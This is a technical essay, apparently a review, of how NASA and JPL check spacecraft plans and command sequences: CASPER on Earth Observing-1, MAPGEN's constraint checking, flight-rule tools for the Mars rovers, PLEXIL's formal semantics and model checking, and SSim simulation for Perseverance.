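The yearly cost of operating the satellite fell from $3.6 million to $1.6 million between the 2005 and 2006 budget years, and JPL credits the software with about $1 million of the saving. JPL also claims a hundredfold increase in science return, but that figure is less convincing because it is based on the ratio of 97,350 megabytes of images to the 837 megabytes that the software selected from them to send down. This is a large saving in transmission, but it does not show that scientists learned a hundred times as much.

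The software was in service for more than 12 years, according to Reich and Chien (2025) in *Mars 2020 Simple Planner*. CASPER also ran for 14 months in 2013 and 2014 on IPEX, a CubeSat (a small, cheap satellite built from standard units). Parjan and Gaines explain in *In OBP We Trust* that its developers used the same kinds of tests. Another JPL planner, MEXEC, had a trial on the CubeSat ASTERIA from 4 to 20 September 2019. Both were technology demonstrations, whereas Earth Observing-1 came to depend on its planner for daily work.

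### Why scenarios were enough for an orbiter

Testing variations of one scenario works only if the real mission stays close to that scenario, and an orbiter's mission usually does. Earth Observing-1's operators could calculate when it would pass over a target or enter the Earth's shadow. An image normally took eight seconds. The satellite also turned, photographed, turned back, transmitted and cleared the recorder in nearly the same order every time. Operators on Earth kept the most complicated job, managing the spin of the wheels that turn the satellite, so CASPER's model did not have to include it.

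A rover's drive has no fixed length. Reich and Chien judged scenario tests insufficient for Perseverance because its hardware was more complex and its surroundings and activities were less predictable.

The Earth Observing-1 team decided early that it could tolerate missing an image but not endangering the satellite, so it concentrated its tests on safety. Many errors in the models got through the test scenarios, but in the cases JPL describes, they led only to a lost image, a missed contact or a few days without the software. The satellite could photograph most targets on a later pass.

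## Flight-rule checking for the Mars rovers

Spirit and Opportunity, which landed on Mars in January 2004, also followed a new plan each sol, but people on Earth built and approved every one. In 2007 engineers proposed running CASPER, Earth Observing-1's planner, on board the two rovers. The mission did not approve it, according to James Hazelrig, a JPL mission systems engineer who spoke in the same 2025 series as Reich and Chien. People continued to plan on the ground, with software that helped them keep each plan within the flight rules.

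For most of the mission that software was MAPGEN (Mixed-initiative Activity Plan Generator), which lets a person and an automated planner build the plan together. *Mixed-Initiative Planning in Space Mission Operations* (Bresina and Morris, 2007) reports that the ground team was still using it every day after the rovers had spent more than two years on Mars.

### Passive and active checking

MAPGEN joined two older programs that handled rules in different ways. Its user interface came from APGEN, a plan editor that JPL had already used on several missions. For each new mission, engineers write files that list the types of activity, their effects on the vehicle's state and the combinations of states that the flight rules forbid. The user arranges activities on a timeline and runs a check. APGEN then simulates the whole plan, calculates quantities such as battery charge, and highlights each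 broken rule. The user fixes the plan by hand and checks it again.

This is passive checking, because the program reports a violation only after someone has created it. APGEN can't help repair the violation, since it stores each activity at a fixed time and keeps no record of how activities depend on one another. If a photograph has to follow a drive and the user moves the drive, the photograph keeps its original time.

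EUROPA, a planning framework from NASA Ames, does keep such a record. It treats the start and end of every activity as variables and links them with constraints in a simple temporal network. In *MAPGEN Planner*, Ai-Chang, Bresina and colleagues illustrate the difference with a picture that the rover must take between 10:10 and 10:30. In APGEN, the user can put the picture at any time and then gets a warning if the time is wrong. With EUROPA running underneath, active checking stops the picture at 10:30 when the user tries to drag it later.

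It works because any time between an event's earliest and latest possible times belongs to at least one schedule that satisfies all the constraints. The program only has to keep the activity inside that range. But EUROPA can't calculate the ranges for a plan that contains a contradiction, so MAPGEN had to keep the plan legal throughout editing.

### The rules that MAPGEN enforced

Bresina, Jónsson and colleagues, in *Mixed-Initiative Planning in MAPGEN*, divide the constraints on time into three kinds:

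| Kind | Example | Who supplied it |
|---|---|---|
| Model constraints | The arm must not move while the rover drives | Engineers, once, in the domain model |
| Daily constraints | Measurements of haze must be at least 30 minutes apart | Scientists, for one sol's plan |
| Expedient constraints | The arm moves first and the rover drives afterwards | The planner, to satisfy a model constraint |

The model constraints included flight rules that forbid two activities from overlapping, and requirements such as having the computer on during a drive. APGEN had no way to enter the daily constraints, so the developers wrote a separate program to enter them, the Constraint Editor.

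A simple temporal network cannot leave the order of activities open, so the planner picks an order, called an expedient constraint, which it can reverse later. The network also does not represent energy, so MAPGEN relied on APGEN's simulation for that.

People still made the judgments that nobody could fully specify. They decided which observations to cut when requests exceeded the rover's resources, and judged whether the battery's charge over the day looked acceptable and how hard it would be to turn the plan into command sequences.

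### One edit, step by step

Suppose a plan contains a 30-minute arm placement, a 60-minute drive and a 10-minute picture, in that order. The drive must end by 13:30, and the camera's heater must run for the 25 minutes before the picture. When the user added the picture, MAPGEN automatically added the heating and the computer time. The user then drags the arm placement to a later time.

1. EUROPA works out how far the placement can move. The drive must start by 12:30 to end by 13:30, so the placement must start by 12:00, and the screen will not let the user drag it any further.
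2. The user drops the placement at 11:40. It now ends at 12:10, which would overlap the drive, so MAPGEN pushes the drive back.
3. The picture has to follow the drive, so it moves too. Its heating moves with it, and so does the period when the computer must be on.
4. Many schedules are legal at this point. MAPGEN shows the one closest to what the user had before, and so moves nothing further than it must.
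5. APGEN recalculates the battery charge. If it falls too low, the user sees the violation and has to decide what to change.

| | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Arm placement | 11:00–11:30 | 11:40–12:10 |
| Drive | 11:45–12:45 | 12:10–13:10 |
| Camera heater | 12:30–12:55 | 12:45–13:10 |
| Picture | 12:55–13:05 | 13:10–13:20 |
| Computer on | 11:00–13:05 | 11:40–13:20 |

An ordinary drag keeps the planner's chosen order, so it can never move the placement past the drive. To reverse the order, the user makes a "super-move", which suspends expedient constraints until the user drops the activity. The planner then looks for a legal plan with the activity as close as possible to the drop point, and leaves the plan unchanged if there is none. In the original plan, the user could drop the placement at 13:00, 15 minutes after the drive.

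A plan that schedules the drive before the arm placement would satisfy every flight rule but might be useless, because the rover could have driven away from the rock the arm was supposed to touch. The relevant rule only forbids the two activities from overlapping, so MAPGEN would accept either order unless a scientist had entered a daily constraint that the placement comes first.

### How much to leave to the planner

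MAPGEN could also build a whole plan automatically. Bresina and colleagues report that this worked well and fitted in nearly as many observations as possible, but users rarely chose it. A member of the ground team, the Tactical Activity Planner, had to present each plan at an approval meeting, which meant understanding it, defending it against criticism from scientists and engineers, and signing for it. Early user tests had already shown that a plan made entirely by software was too hard to analyse in the time available.

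Users preferred to select a few observations, have the planner fit them into the existing plan, and repeat this until the plan was full. The result was much like the fully automatic plan, but users had seen it being built and could adjust it along the way. They also had a complete plan at almost any moment if time ran out. For finer control, they could choose one activity and an approximate time, and the planner would place it as near to that time as it could.

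The planner had to answer quickly, so it didn't try every possibility. It limited the search effort for each activity according to the activity's priority, and left out any activity it couldn't place within that limit. It could therefore reject an observation that a longer search would have fit into the plan.

The users' preference for small steps seems right for a process that depends on human approval, since reviewers in a meeting can't catch many problems in a plan that its presenter doesn't understand. Ai-Chang, Bresina and colleagues write in *MAPGEN* that the system let engineers build more complex plans, with more science, in less time. They give no measurements, so it is hard to say how much the plans improved.

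### What users disliked

The most frequent problem was that MAPGEN could not usefully explain why it refused a change. In the example, the user cannot start the arm placement at 12:15 because 30 minutes of placement and 60 minutes of driving would end at 13:45, 15 minutes too late. MAPGEN could give such reasons as a smallest set of constraints that cannot all hold. But in real plans an explanation could run to hundreds of constraints, because each activity expanded into many smaller ones with their own constraints, and the planner's ordering choices connected these to distant parts of the plan. During plan building, only the developers used the explanations, and they used them to find bugs.

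Bresina and colleagues later tried merging the steps that a user would take for granted, which made typical explanations from the mission about ten times shorter. This only partly solved the problem, because an explanation with 300 constraints would still have about 30 parts.

Users also had no proper way to state a preference. A scientist could require three pictures of the sky to be between 30 minutes and six hours apart, but couldn't ask for the widest spacing that would fit. They could restrict a measurement to between 10:00 and 15:00, but couldn't say that noon was best. Users could get closer to what they wanted by repeatedly tightening and loosening the limits, but this took too long.

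A third complaint was about active checking itself. People rearranging a crowded plan often want to break a rule for a few minutes, but MAPGEN didn't permit this. To swap two activities, an operator often had to delete one, move the other and then reinsert the first. The developers designed a way to switch rules off and on during editing, but never got the chance to build it.

### Checking the command sequences

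After the approval meeting, the team used the plan to write command sequences and checked those as well, because a legal plan can lead to an illegal sequence. In the example, the plan gives the camera heater 25 minutes, but the person writing the sequence might schedule the switch-off command ten minutes too early. MAPGEN cannot detect this error because it works with activities, not individual commands.

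JPL has traditionally used a program called SEQGEN to check flight rules. It expands the sequences into one time-ordered list of commands, tracks the state each command should leave the spacecraft in, and reports any flight rules the list breaks. The check is passive, like APGEN's, but SEQGEN checks something closer to what the vehicle will execute. It also uses its own description of the rules and the spacecraft, so it can catch mistakes in the planner's domain model unless both descriptions share them.

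The difficulty of checking flight rules depends on how the mission writes its sequences. On LADEE, a NASA spacecraft that orbited the Moon, each sequence was a plain list of commands without loops or conditions, so an automatic checker could go through the commands in order, and the team used one throughout the mission. A rover's master sequence starts other sequences, several of which may run at once, so the order of the commands depends on when each sequence starts and how long it takes.

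### Plan Advisor on Curiosity

Lessons from MAPGEN shaped MSLICE, the planning software for Curiosity, which landed in 2012. MSLICE includes a Plan Advisor, which Hazelrig describes as a response to feedback from Spirit and Opportunity. *Scheduling and Planning Interface for Exploration (SPIFe)* describes the idea behind the Plan Advisor in a related planning tool from NASA Ames. The Ames tool displays violations on the timeline, marks the activities responsible, and offers quick ways to apply common fixes. Users control the plan and request automatic help only when it seems useful.

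This returned to passive checking, but with the repair tools that APGEN lacked. A user can leave a conflict in place while working on another part of the plan. According to Tech Briefs, a magazine of NASA technology summaries, the process still ends with a plan that breaks no flight rules and has passed a check by a program the mission has approved. Allowing temporary violations seems sensible as long as nobody can overlook them, since a violation does no harm until uplink.

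### Rule checks on Perseverance

Perseverance's planning software mixes the two approaches. According to Deliz and colleagues, COCPIT does not save a setting outside the range that the Activity Dictionary permits, which is active checking. It only warns about other problems, such as a predicted electrical current above the operating limit. *Simple Planner on Mars2020* (Connell, Reich and colleagues, 2025) describes a program called Crosscheck, which MAPGEN's users had no equivalent of. When Copilot, the ground scheduler, leaves an activity out, Crosscheck shows the steps Copilot took and explains the failure.

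Once editing is finished, someone with the right permissions can lock the plan to prevent accidental changes after the final review. The team still has to check the sequences against the flight rules. Hazelrig reports that when the mission was preparing for its February 2021 landing, it had automated the checks for about 60 of roughly 800 rules. He calls the rest of the work "heavily manual". Each team looked after its own rules, and engineers had written some of the automatic checks in a hurry. The mission was also trying to shorten a planning shift to five hours, so the time for reading rules was shrinking.

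For each flight rule, the team records a disposition, which is a decision about that day's plan, such as that the sequences obey the rule or that the rule does not apply. The mission's RuleCheck program helps report these dispositions. If the team wants to break a rule, it requests a waiver, which makes a named exception for the current plan and leaves the rule in force for the next one. Written agreements between the mission's teams set out how to request and submit waivers and how to report dispositions.

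JPL does not appear to have published a more recent figure than 60 of 800, but it has added automatic checks since. *Tower*, a JPL program originally written for Perseverance and Curiosity, reads the results of other programs, including SEQGEN, and combines them into a report on every rule in the mission's official list. Each check is marked passed, flagged, violated or information only. If two of a rule's three checks pass and the third is flagged, Tower flags the whole rule for a person to look at.

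Tower runs each check separately, so if a bug crashes one, the others still finish. The report always lists the affected rule as needing a person's attention. A check that runs without crashing but wrongly passes a bad sequence is more dangerous, and the main defence against it is testing. JPL asks the writer of each check to supply at least one example that should pass and one that should fail. Two examples will expose a check that always passes, but not one that goes wrong only in an unusual case.

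### Why many rules resist automation

A mission can have hundreds or thousands of flight rules. According to JPL's *FRESH*, which describes a program for screening command sequences, they typically record faults that engineers found in development but did not fully fix, quirks of the design, and ways of operating that the team wants to avoid. One such quirk on Perseverance is that switching the sample handling arm's heater on or off puts extra load on the arm, which can spoil its force measurements and even damage it. The rover therefore has to stay awake through several activities instead of sleeping between them.

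JPL finds that nearly every rule, at least in part, forbids a command under a certain condition, sometimes only when the command has certain settings or comes within a set number of seconds of another command. Many conditions, like the motor temperature in the mast rule, have to be predicted, and predictions can differ. Hazelrig said in March 2025 that the Perseverance mission was using three different models of the rover's power and had not yet reconciled them. A plan could pass a rule about the lowest permitted battery charge with one model and fail it with another.

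Rules about timing between sequences are similarly hard to check. Suppose a rule forbids two commands within 30 seconds of each other. One sequence sends the first command 10 seconds after it starts, and another sends the second command 5 seconds after it starts. Whether the rover breaks the rule depends on when the master sequence starts each of them, so the two sequences alone are not enough to check it. FRESH does not simulate sequences and reads the times in only one sequence at a time, so JPL warns against relying on it for such rules. SEQGEN can check them by expanding everything, if its predicted durations are right.

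Other rules depend on what the team is trying to do. A hypothetical example is a rule against moving the arm unless the team has reviewed the new position. No command or sensor reading records whether the review was good enough, and if an engineer added a checkbox, the program could confirm only that someone had ticked it. People also know about current conditions that would take a lot of code to represent, such as whether the rover is in its protective safe mode or behaved strangely last night. They can often decide in seconds whether a condition holds, when a programmer would need weeks to cover all its rare cases.

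Waivers also limit how strictly software should enforce a rule, as Barrett and colleagues argued. MAPGEN could block an arm movement during a drive, but for rules with exceptions, it works better to report violations for a person to review.

People therefore have to read fewer rules than the low share of automated rules suggests. If 500 of 800 rules restrict commands that do not appear in today's sequences, a program can clear all 500 without evaluating their conditions, even if it could not fully check any of them on a day when those commands were used. JPL says that a good implementation of FRESH often cuts thousands of rules to between 20 and 50 for people to judge. That is a general figure, and JPL lists the Perseverance version only as a prototype, so it doesn't show how many rules the rover's team reads each day.

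Another approach applies active checking to commands by writing the sequences with software that already follows the flight rules. Perseverance's ArmSketch program takes the planned arm activities, orders them to keep movement short, finds collision-free paths and produces a command sequence that follows the rules.

Every automated rule also adds code that can be wrong. In another 2025 talk in the series with Reich and Chien, Nick Waldram reviews the 159 problem reports the mission had filed since Perseverance began using its onboard scheduler in October 2023. Of these, 25 involved the new way of planning. One cause was a ground model that wrongly encoded which activities could run at the same time. The mission caught far more of the 25 problems on the ground than on Mars, many of them while simulating the command load.

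## PLEXIL, a plan language with a formal semantics

To check a plan against a flight rule, one has to know exactly what the vehicle will do when it executes the plan. This is fairly clear for a plain list of timed commands, but less so for a plan with loops, conditions and activities that run in parallel, because the checking program and the onboard executive may interpret it differently. Such a plan could pass its check on Earth and then behave differently on the vehicle.

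Researchers at NASA and Carnegie Mellon University designed the Plan Execution Interchange Language (PLEXIL) so that every plan has one clear meaning. People or planning software can write the plans. Estlin, Jónsson and colleagues defined the language in *Plan Execution Interchange Language (PLEXIL)* (2006). Other researchers then gave it a formal semantics, a mathematical definition of what each plan does.

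### Plans as trees of nodes

A PLEXIL plan is a tree of nodes. The nodes at the ends of the branches do the work. A command node sends a command, for example, and an assignment node stores a value in a variable. A list node groups other nodes, called its children, which all become active together. If the children have to run in a certain order, the plan's author must write that order as conditions. A node can have several kinds:

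- Start, end, skip and repeat conditions control when the executive begins the node, ends it, passes over it or runs it again.
- The executive checks a precondition just before the node runs and a postcondition just after.
- An invariant must hold for as long as the node runs.

If a precondition, postcondition or invariant does not hold, the node fails, and other nodes can react to the failure.

Each node is in one of seven states. It begins as *inactive* and becomes *waiting* when its parent starts. Once its start condition is true, it moves to *executing* and then to *iteration ended*. From there it goes back to *waiting* if it repeats, or on to *finished*. The other two states are *finishing*, for a list node whose children are still stopping, and *failing*, for a node that the executive is aborting.

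Dowek, Muñoz and Păsăreanu, in *A Formal Analysis Framework for PLEXIL* (2007), give a short plan called SafeDrive as an example. Its list node repeats as long as no wheel is stuck, and it has three children:

| Node | Starts when | Action |
|---|---|---|
| OneMeter | The list starts | Drive one metre |
| TakePic | OneMeter has finished and there are fewer than 10 pictures | Take a picture |
| Counter | TakePic has finished | Add 1 to the number of pictures |

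The rules of the language reveal a flaw in this plan. After the tenth picture the list repeats and the rover drives an eleventh metre. TakePic can no longer start, so Counter can't either, and the list waits for them forever. A later version of the plan has an end condition that stops it after ten pictures.

A second problem is that the rover may take each picture while still moving. According to PLEXIL's documentation (2021), a command node normally finishes when the executive receives an acknowledgement of the command. The sample interface in NASA's *Plan Execution Interchange Language (PLEXIL) Software User's Manual* (2018) sends the acknowledgement as soon as the command has gone out. With that interface, OneMeter would finish before the rover had driven its metre. The plan would need an end condition that waits for the drive to be complete.

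Missing sensor readings also need a fixed meaning, so a PLEXIL condition can be true, false or unknown. Under the 2007 rules, a node with an unknown precondition fails. Under the 2021 documentation, the node can run unless the precondition is false. For example, if a drive requires the battery to be at least half full and the battery reading is missing, the rover would stay where it was under the 2007 rules but drive under the 2021 documentation.

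### From one node to a whole plan

The semantics consists of five relations, each built on the one before. An invented example shows how they work. Two nodes, Mild and Cold, store the number of minutes to heat a camera motor in the same variable, which starts at 0. Mild stores 10 if the temperature is −70 °C or warmer, and Cold stores 20 if it is −70 °C or colder. The plan's author has overlooked that both conditions are true at exactly −70 °C. Both nodes are waiting when a reading of −70 °C arrives.

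1. The *atomic relation* describes how a single node changes. One of its rules moves a waiting node to *executing* if its start condition and precondition are true. There were 38 rules in 2007 and 42 by 2010, and a fixed order of precedence decides which one applies.
2. The *micro relation* makes every node that can change do so at the same moment, using the values from before the step. Mild and Cold both start in one micro step, and both try to store their number in the next.
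3. The *quiescence relation* repeats micro steps until no node can change any further.
4. The *macro relation* describes the reaction to an outside event. The executive copies in the new sensor readings and then runs the plan until it is quiescent.
5. The *execution relation* repeats macro steps for a whole series of events, such as a day of temperature readings.

Mild and Cold write to the same variable in the same micro step, so the result depends on the priorities that the author gave them:

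| Priorities | Stored heating time |
|---|---|
| Mild has the higher priority | 10 minutes |
| Cold has the higher priority | 20 minutes |
| The priorities are equal | 0 minutes, because neither node's value counts |

The rule makes the result predictable but not necessarily correct. With equal priorities, a later node that used this number would not heat the motor. If one node had written a micro step after the other, there would have been no conflict, and the later value would have replaced the earlier one.

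### What the researchers proved

Dowek and colleagues wrote the semantics in PVS, a program that checks mathematical proofs, and used it to prove several properties of the language. Their proofs contain 172 lemmas.

One property is determinism. If two runs of a plan receive the same sequence of sensor readings, they end in the same state. Nobody knows the readings before a flight, but a team can record them and replay them on Earth to see what the plan did. (Replaying readings would not have reproduced the deadlock in Remote Agent's executive, which depended on when the processor switched threads.)

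By a related theorem, a plan's behaviour is predictable while no outside events occur, even if nobody knows what the sensors will read. This works because the executive uses one copy of the readings for a whole macro step. If a node reads the temperature, a loop counts to ten, and another node reads the temperature again, the two values always match in PLEXIL. They can differ in a variant defined by Dowek and colleagues, which refreshes the readings after every micro step. The drawback of the single copy is that the last steps of a long macro step may use old data.

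The researchers also proved compositionality: two plans with no node or variable names in common behave the same side by side as they do alone. An engineer could therefore check a drive plan and a camera plan separately. The proof requires that the test for whether an outside event has occurred not depend on which plan is running. The theorem did not cover the faster test in the real executive, which first checked whether the changed readings appeared in the plan. The theorem also takes the sensor readings as given. On a real rover, the drive would drain the battery that the camera plan depends on, so the camera plan would receive different readings when the two ran together.

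A macro step is not guaranteed to end. Dowek and colleagues give the example of a node that adds 1 to a variable and repeats as long as the variable is not negative. The executive would never finish this loop, so it would never get to the next event, even a report of a stuck wheel. They describe two variants that prevent this, one that ends every macro step after a single micro step and one that limits the number of repeats. In both, the executive may have to handle the next event before the plan has finished reacting to the last one.

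### Running the semantics in Maude

The PVS version can support proofs but can't run a plan. Dowek, Muñoz and Rocha (2010), in *Rewriting Logic Semantics of a Plan Execution Language*, therefore wrote the semantics again in Maude, a language in which a definition made of rules is also a program. The Maude version is about 1,000 lines long. Developers can use it to run plans, to test an executive against it by comparing results on the same plan and events, and to check a single plan with Maude's model checker.

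Maude applies rules one at a time, whereas PLEXIL's nodes change together. If a plan has *x* = 1 and *y* = 2, and one node sets *x* to *y* while another sets *y* to *x*, PLEXIL swaps the two values. If the first node acted before the second, both values would end up as 2. The researchers solved this by calculating all the changes from the old values, keeping them in a list, and making them together at the end of the micro step. They proved that this gives the correct result for any language whose single steps are deterministic.

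When they ran a variety of plans in Maude, they found two faults in the semantics. An earlier version of the assignment rules let writes happen one after the other, as in the failed swap. Some list nodes could also loop forever because the definitions of certain conditions lacked detail. The earlier proofs had missed both faults because neither contradicted the theorems, since a language can be deterministic and still give wrong results. The PLEXIL developers adopted the researchers' corrections.

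### The PLEXIL5 environment

Few engineers know Maude, so researchers built a graphical program called PLEXIL5 on top of it. *A Graphical Environment for the Semantic Validation of a Plan Execution Language* (Cadavid, Muñoz and Rocha, 2009) describes a prototype that had already helped its developers find and correct a faulty rule for assigning variables. *A Formal Interactive Verification Environment for the Plan Execution Interchange Language* (Rocha, Cadavid and colleagues, 2012) describes a version with model checking added. A user loads a plan and a script of sensor readings, which can include random values, then runs the plan step by step or checks whether the plan's conditions always hold. If a condition can fail, PLEXIL5 shows a counterexample.

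Their main example is a 252-line plan for a driver using cruise control. The car passes a side road with merging traffic and then reaches a traffic light, and the property to check is that it never enters the junction on red. PLEXIL5 found a way to break it:

1. The driver sets the cruise control to a moderate speed.
2. Another car is merging, so the driver speeds up to let it in behind.
3. The light turns yellow, and the driver takes a foot off the accelerator to roll to a stop.
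4. The cruise control is still on and holds the car at moderate speed.
5. The driver brakes too late, and the car is moving through the junction when the light is red.

This happens only if there is merging traffic, and the driver lets it in behind and chooses to roll to a stop. A test of any other combination would have passed. The fix is a start condition that allows rolling to a stop only when the cruise control is off.

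The developers of PLEXIL also used the program to try out changes to the language. For example, they considered whether a loop that depends on a sensor should get a new reading on each pass. New readings keep the loop up to date, but fetching them can slow the plan. The developers also tried an exit condition, now part of the language, that lets a plan interrupt a node cleanly.

PLEXIL5 does not support arrays or the part of PLEXIL that describes the resources each command needs, so it can't check whether two commands together would overload a power supply. Rocha and colleagues had also not yet studied how well it handles large plans.

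### Searching without fixed sensor values

The three yes-or-no choices in the driving example have only eight combinations, but a temperature can have an enormous number of values. In *Rewriting Modulo SMT and Open System Analysis* (2014), Rocha, Meseguer and Muñoz therefore treat the temperature reading as an unknown. As the search follows each branch of the plan, it collects the conditions that the reading must meet and passes them to a constraint solver, a program that checks whether all the conditions can be true together.

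Their test plan has the same kind of error as the heating plan. One node stores 1 in *x* if the reading *S* is at least 0, and another stores 2 if *S* is at most 0. With no limit on *S*, the solver finds that both conditions can hold, so the search reports a conflict over *x*. If *S* is at least 1, the second condition can't hold, and the search proves there is no conflict. Each search took about half a second of processor time and covered infinitely many readings.

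For the heating plan, the same method should find the conflict at −70 °C, and the author could remove it by letting Cold start only below that temperature. The search is useful because priorities are optional in PLEXIL, and an author who has not noticed a conflict has no reason to set them. But this plan has only two working nodes, so it is weak evidence of how the method would perform on a full day's plan.

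Biatek, Whalen and colleagues (2014), in *Analysis and Testing of PLEXIL Plans*, translated plans into Java and generated test cases with Symbolic PathFinder, which treats inputs as unknowns. For a version of SafeDrive, they got 8,191 tests in about five minutes. For a much larger plan covering part of the International Space Station, they got at most 28 tests at a search depth of 10, and at a depth of 15 the search hit its 20-minute limit.

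This work exposed two more faults in the language. When the condition in a PLEXIL if-then-else was unknown, the whole node stopped responding. A rover told to drive if its battery was above some level and to sleep otherwise might do neither if the reading was missing. The other fault was a missing transition between node states, which let nodes run out of order. When the researchers ran one of their test cases on NASA's reference executive, the executive crashed. The PLEXIL team corrected both faults.

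By then the language had formal definitions in both PVS and Maude. Biatek and colleagues comment that a formal definition may be incorrect, and that testing can find faults by luck. PLEXIL's history supports them, since running plans exposed faults that the proofs had missed. The theorems covered only the properties that someone had thought to state.

### The executive and the semantics

All these checks analyse what a plan does according to the semantics, but on a vehicle the executive runs the plan. Cadavid and colleagues state that the executive's developers used the semantics as a guide, but that nobody had formally verified that the executive follows it. The two also differ in structure, because an executive can use shortcuts to save computing time. If they give different results for a plan, the error may be in the semantics, because the executive may be closer to what the language's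 designers intended. Comparing the two can reveal such differences, but people have to decide which one to correct.

There appears to be no published proof that closes this gap. NASA's *Formal Semantics of PLEXIL*, a list of its formal work on the language, has no entry after 2012, and the two studies from 2014 analysed plans and the language's rules. The language has also changed. In 2007, each reaction to an outside event was a single macro step. In the 2021 documentation, a macro step ends whenever the plan assigns a variable or sends a command, and one reaction can contain several macro steps. The published proofs are about the older arrangement, though both may well give the same results.

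The 2021 documentation also warns that when several nodes can run in the same reaction, their order is unspecified. If a heater has to be on before a camera, the plan must specify that order, even if the executive has always started the heater first.

The 2018 manual describes NASA's PLEXIL application for spacecraft flight software as research-level software for non-critical systems and demonstrations. Its developers had reviewed the code and checked it against requirements, but not to NASA's standard for safety-critical software.

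Most uses have been of that kind. PLEXIL's user's guide (2024) lists a Mars drill prototype tested in the Canadian Arctic, the K10 rover, a habitat for astronauts and a simulated lander for ocean worlds. Dalal's *Overview of the PLEXIL Plan Execution Technology and its Applications* (2019) describes projects that used PLEXIL to automate flight procedures for aircraft and drones. Engineers also built PLEXIL into the flight software of the lunar orbiter LADEE as an experiment, but the experiment never reached space.

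PLEXIL has since run in orbit. NASA used it in the extended mission of Starling, a swarm of small satellites, to test software that lets the satellites make decisions together. PLEXIL plans set up, shut down and restored the radio links between the satellites as radio conditions and orbital positions changed. This was a demonstration, a use the manual allows.

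## Simulating command sequences on Earth before uplink

A formal semantics defines how an executive should carry out a plan, but the software on the vehicle may behave differently. JPL narrows that gap for its Mars rovers by running the commands through the flight software on Earth, with the vehicle and terrain simulated. Unlike a check against the flight rules, the simulation predicts the rover's state after each command, so it can expose a sequence that breaks no rule but does the wrong thing.

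Perseverance's planners set a cutoff time for every drive so that it can't delay later activities. At that time, the flight software stops the drive by raising an error, then rejects further movement commands until the sequence clears the error, as Verma, Maimone and colleagues (2023) explain in *Results from the First Year and a Half of Mars 2020*. Suppose the planners add a turn after the drive to give the rover's antenna a clear view of Earth, but forget the command that clears the error. Every command is legal, and the turn works if the drive finishes early, but if the drive lasts until its cutoff time, the rover never turns. A simulation of the longer drive would show the rover parked at the wrong angle.

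The rule checker SEQGEN also predicts states, but it uses its own description of each command. If that description left out the refusal, SEQGEN would predict a successful turn. A simulator that runs the flight software doesn't need such a description.

### From HyperDrive to SSim

The drivers of Spirit and Opportunity used the Rover Sequencing and Visualization Program (RSVP). Linux Journal's *Driving the Mars Rovers* describes its two main parts: RoSE, a text editor for all the spacecraft's commands, and HyperDrive, a 3D terrain display for planning drives, arm movements and images. RSVP also had a rehearsal tool that ran the sequence through modules of the onboard software and calculated the rover's posture on a 3D model of the ground, according to *Physical-based simulation for Mars Exploration Rover tactical sequencing* (2005).

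For Curiosity, RoSE had a live link to SEQGEN, which supplied time, power and temperature, while HyperDrive was coupled to the flight software for navigation, motors and the arm (Tech Briefs, 2013). JPL's *RSVP for MSL* also mentions SSim (Surface Simulation), a program that emulates driving and arm commands. SSim became the main simulator for Perseverance. *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Mission Systems Engineering* (Hazelrig, Biehl et al., 2025) reports that JPL had compared SSim with SEQGEN, taking into account the plan to put a scheduler on board. An onboard scheduler lets the rover change the start times of its activities, so a list of commands at fixed times no longer describes its day.

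### Sixty simulations a day

SSim takes as input the command sequences, the rover's saved settings, its posture, an elevation map of the terrain and any onboard files that the sequences use. It runs the flight software on these inputs and produces the messages the rover would send and a record of how the rover would move. The robotics team runs about 60 simulations per planning day, averaging around 20 seconds each, or about 20 minutes of computing in total. Simulating a weekend plan that covers three sols can take a couple of minutes.

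The speed matters because the mission's target for a planning shift is five hours. Four months before landing, the team still needed more than two hours to package the commands for each uplink. By March 2025, Hazelrig and colleagues reported an average of under six hours for a single-sol plan, including a simulation of the whole command load.

Fast simulation also changed how rover drivers work. On earlier rovers, they had to stop revising a drive partway through the shift to leave time to tune its commands by hand. Perseverance's drivers place waypoints on a 3D map in a program called MobSketch, which writes the commands. SSim simulates them, and the predicted wheel tracks appear on the map. The drivers can keep changing the route until the team locks the sequences for uplink.

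A simulation must also start with the same settings and state as the real rover. The rover stores several hundred thousand settings and state values that survive a restart, so a setting from an earlier sol can still be in force. For example, if a driver lowered the permitted tilt from 20 degrees to 15 last week, a simulation using the old limit would show the rover crossing an 18-degree slope where the real one would stop.

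Engineers therefore load the rover's actual values from telemetry every planning day. The rover's processor arranges them in memory differently from a workstation, so JPL wrote a program, NPM Direct, that works out both arrangements from the flight software's code and converts one to the other. Curiosity's engineers had relied on scripts that inferred the values from other telemetry, which took a lot of work and could introduce errors. NPM Direct can also convert old values to the format of a new software version, which has let JPL test new versions on hundreds of plans from earlier sols.

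### How the simulated sol differs from the real one

SSim generates a schedule from the plan file that the onboard scheduler will use, then simulates the execution and any rescheduling. Connell and colleagues list three differences from what happens in flight:

| | On the rover | In SSim |
|---|---|---|
| Rescheduling | Starts when a real activity ends early or late | Starts at other moments, because simulated activities last a different time |
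| Battery charge | Estimated on board during the sol | Predicted |
| Temperatures | Measured | Predicted |

After a night colder than forecast, the rover would measure the low temperature, heat the camera motor for longer and delay the photographs, or drop them if the delay became too long. SSim would show the photographs starting on time. The elevation map has a similar limit, since it records the shape of the ground but not how firmly the wheels will grip it.

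A single simulation also shows only one way a sol could unfold. JPL first intended to explore many of them before approving a plan. *Onboard Planning for the Mars 2020 Perseverance Rover* (Gaines, Chien and colleagues, 2022) describes a prototype that estimated the range of outcomes by running a plan many times under randomly varied conditions, a method called Monte Carlo simulation. The mission settled for simulating the most likely case and dealing with real problems as they arise.

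Hazelrig and colleagues defend this choice. Limits on which activities can overlap, required orderings and the scientists' time windows leave few substantially different versions of a day, and the flight software has its own protections. The team also doesn't write plans that branch, so the rover never drills instead of making a planned drive. The argument is convincing for the order of activities but weaker for battery charge and temperature, where one bad prediction can affect everything that follows.

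SSim is also deterministic, so the same inputs always give the same result. This helps planners, because any change in the outcome must come from something they changed. But it makes SSim a poor way to find faults that depend on the exact timing of events, like the deadlock in Remote Agent. Perseverance had a timing fault during a drive on sol 390, when a request to save the rover's position in a file reached a part of the software that couldn't handle it at that moment. The rover restarted in safe mode, and the mission lost four days of driving. The team prevented a repeat by no longer saving that file, which duplicated other data.

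The mission depends heavily on SSim despite these limits. When the mission adopted the onboard scheduler, it listed the conditions for returning to fixed master sequences, including any SSim problem that left a gap in command checking.

### Testbeds with more real parts

For tests that need more realism or more time than a planning shift allows, JPL has other venues. Reich and Chien list which parts of each are real:

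| Venue | Real | Simulated | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plansim | The onboard scheduler | The other flight software, the computer and all other hardware | Fastest |
| Workstation test set | All the flight software | The computer and all other hardware | Six to eight times real time |
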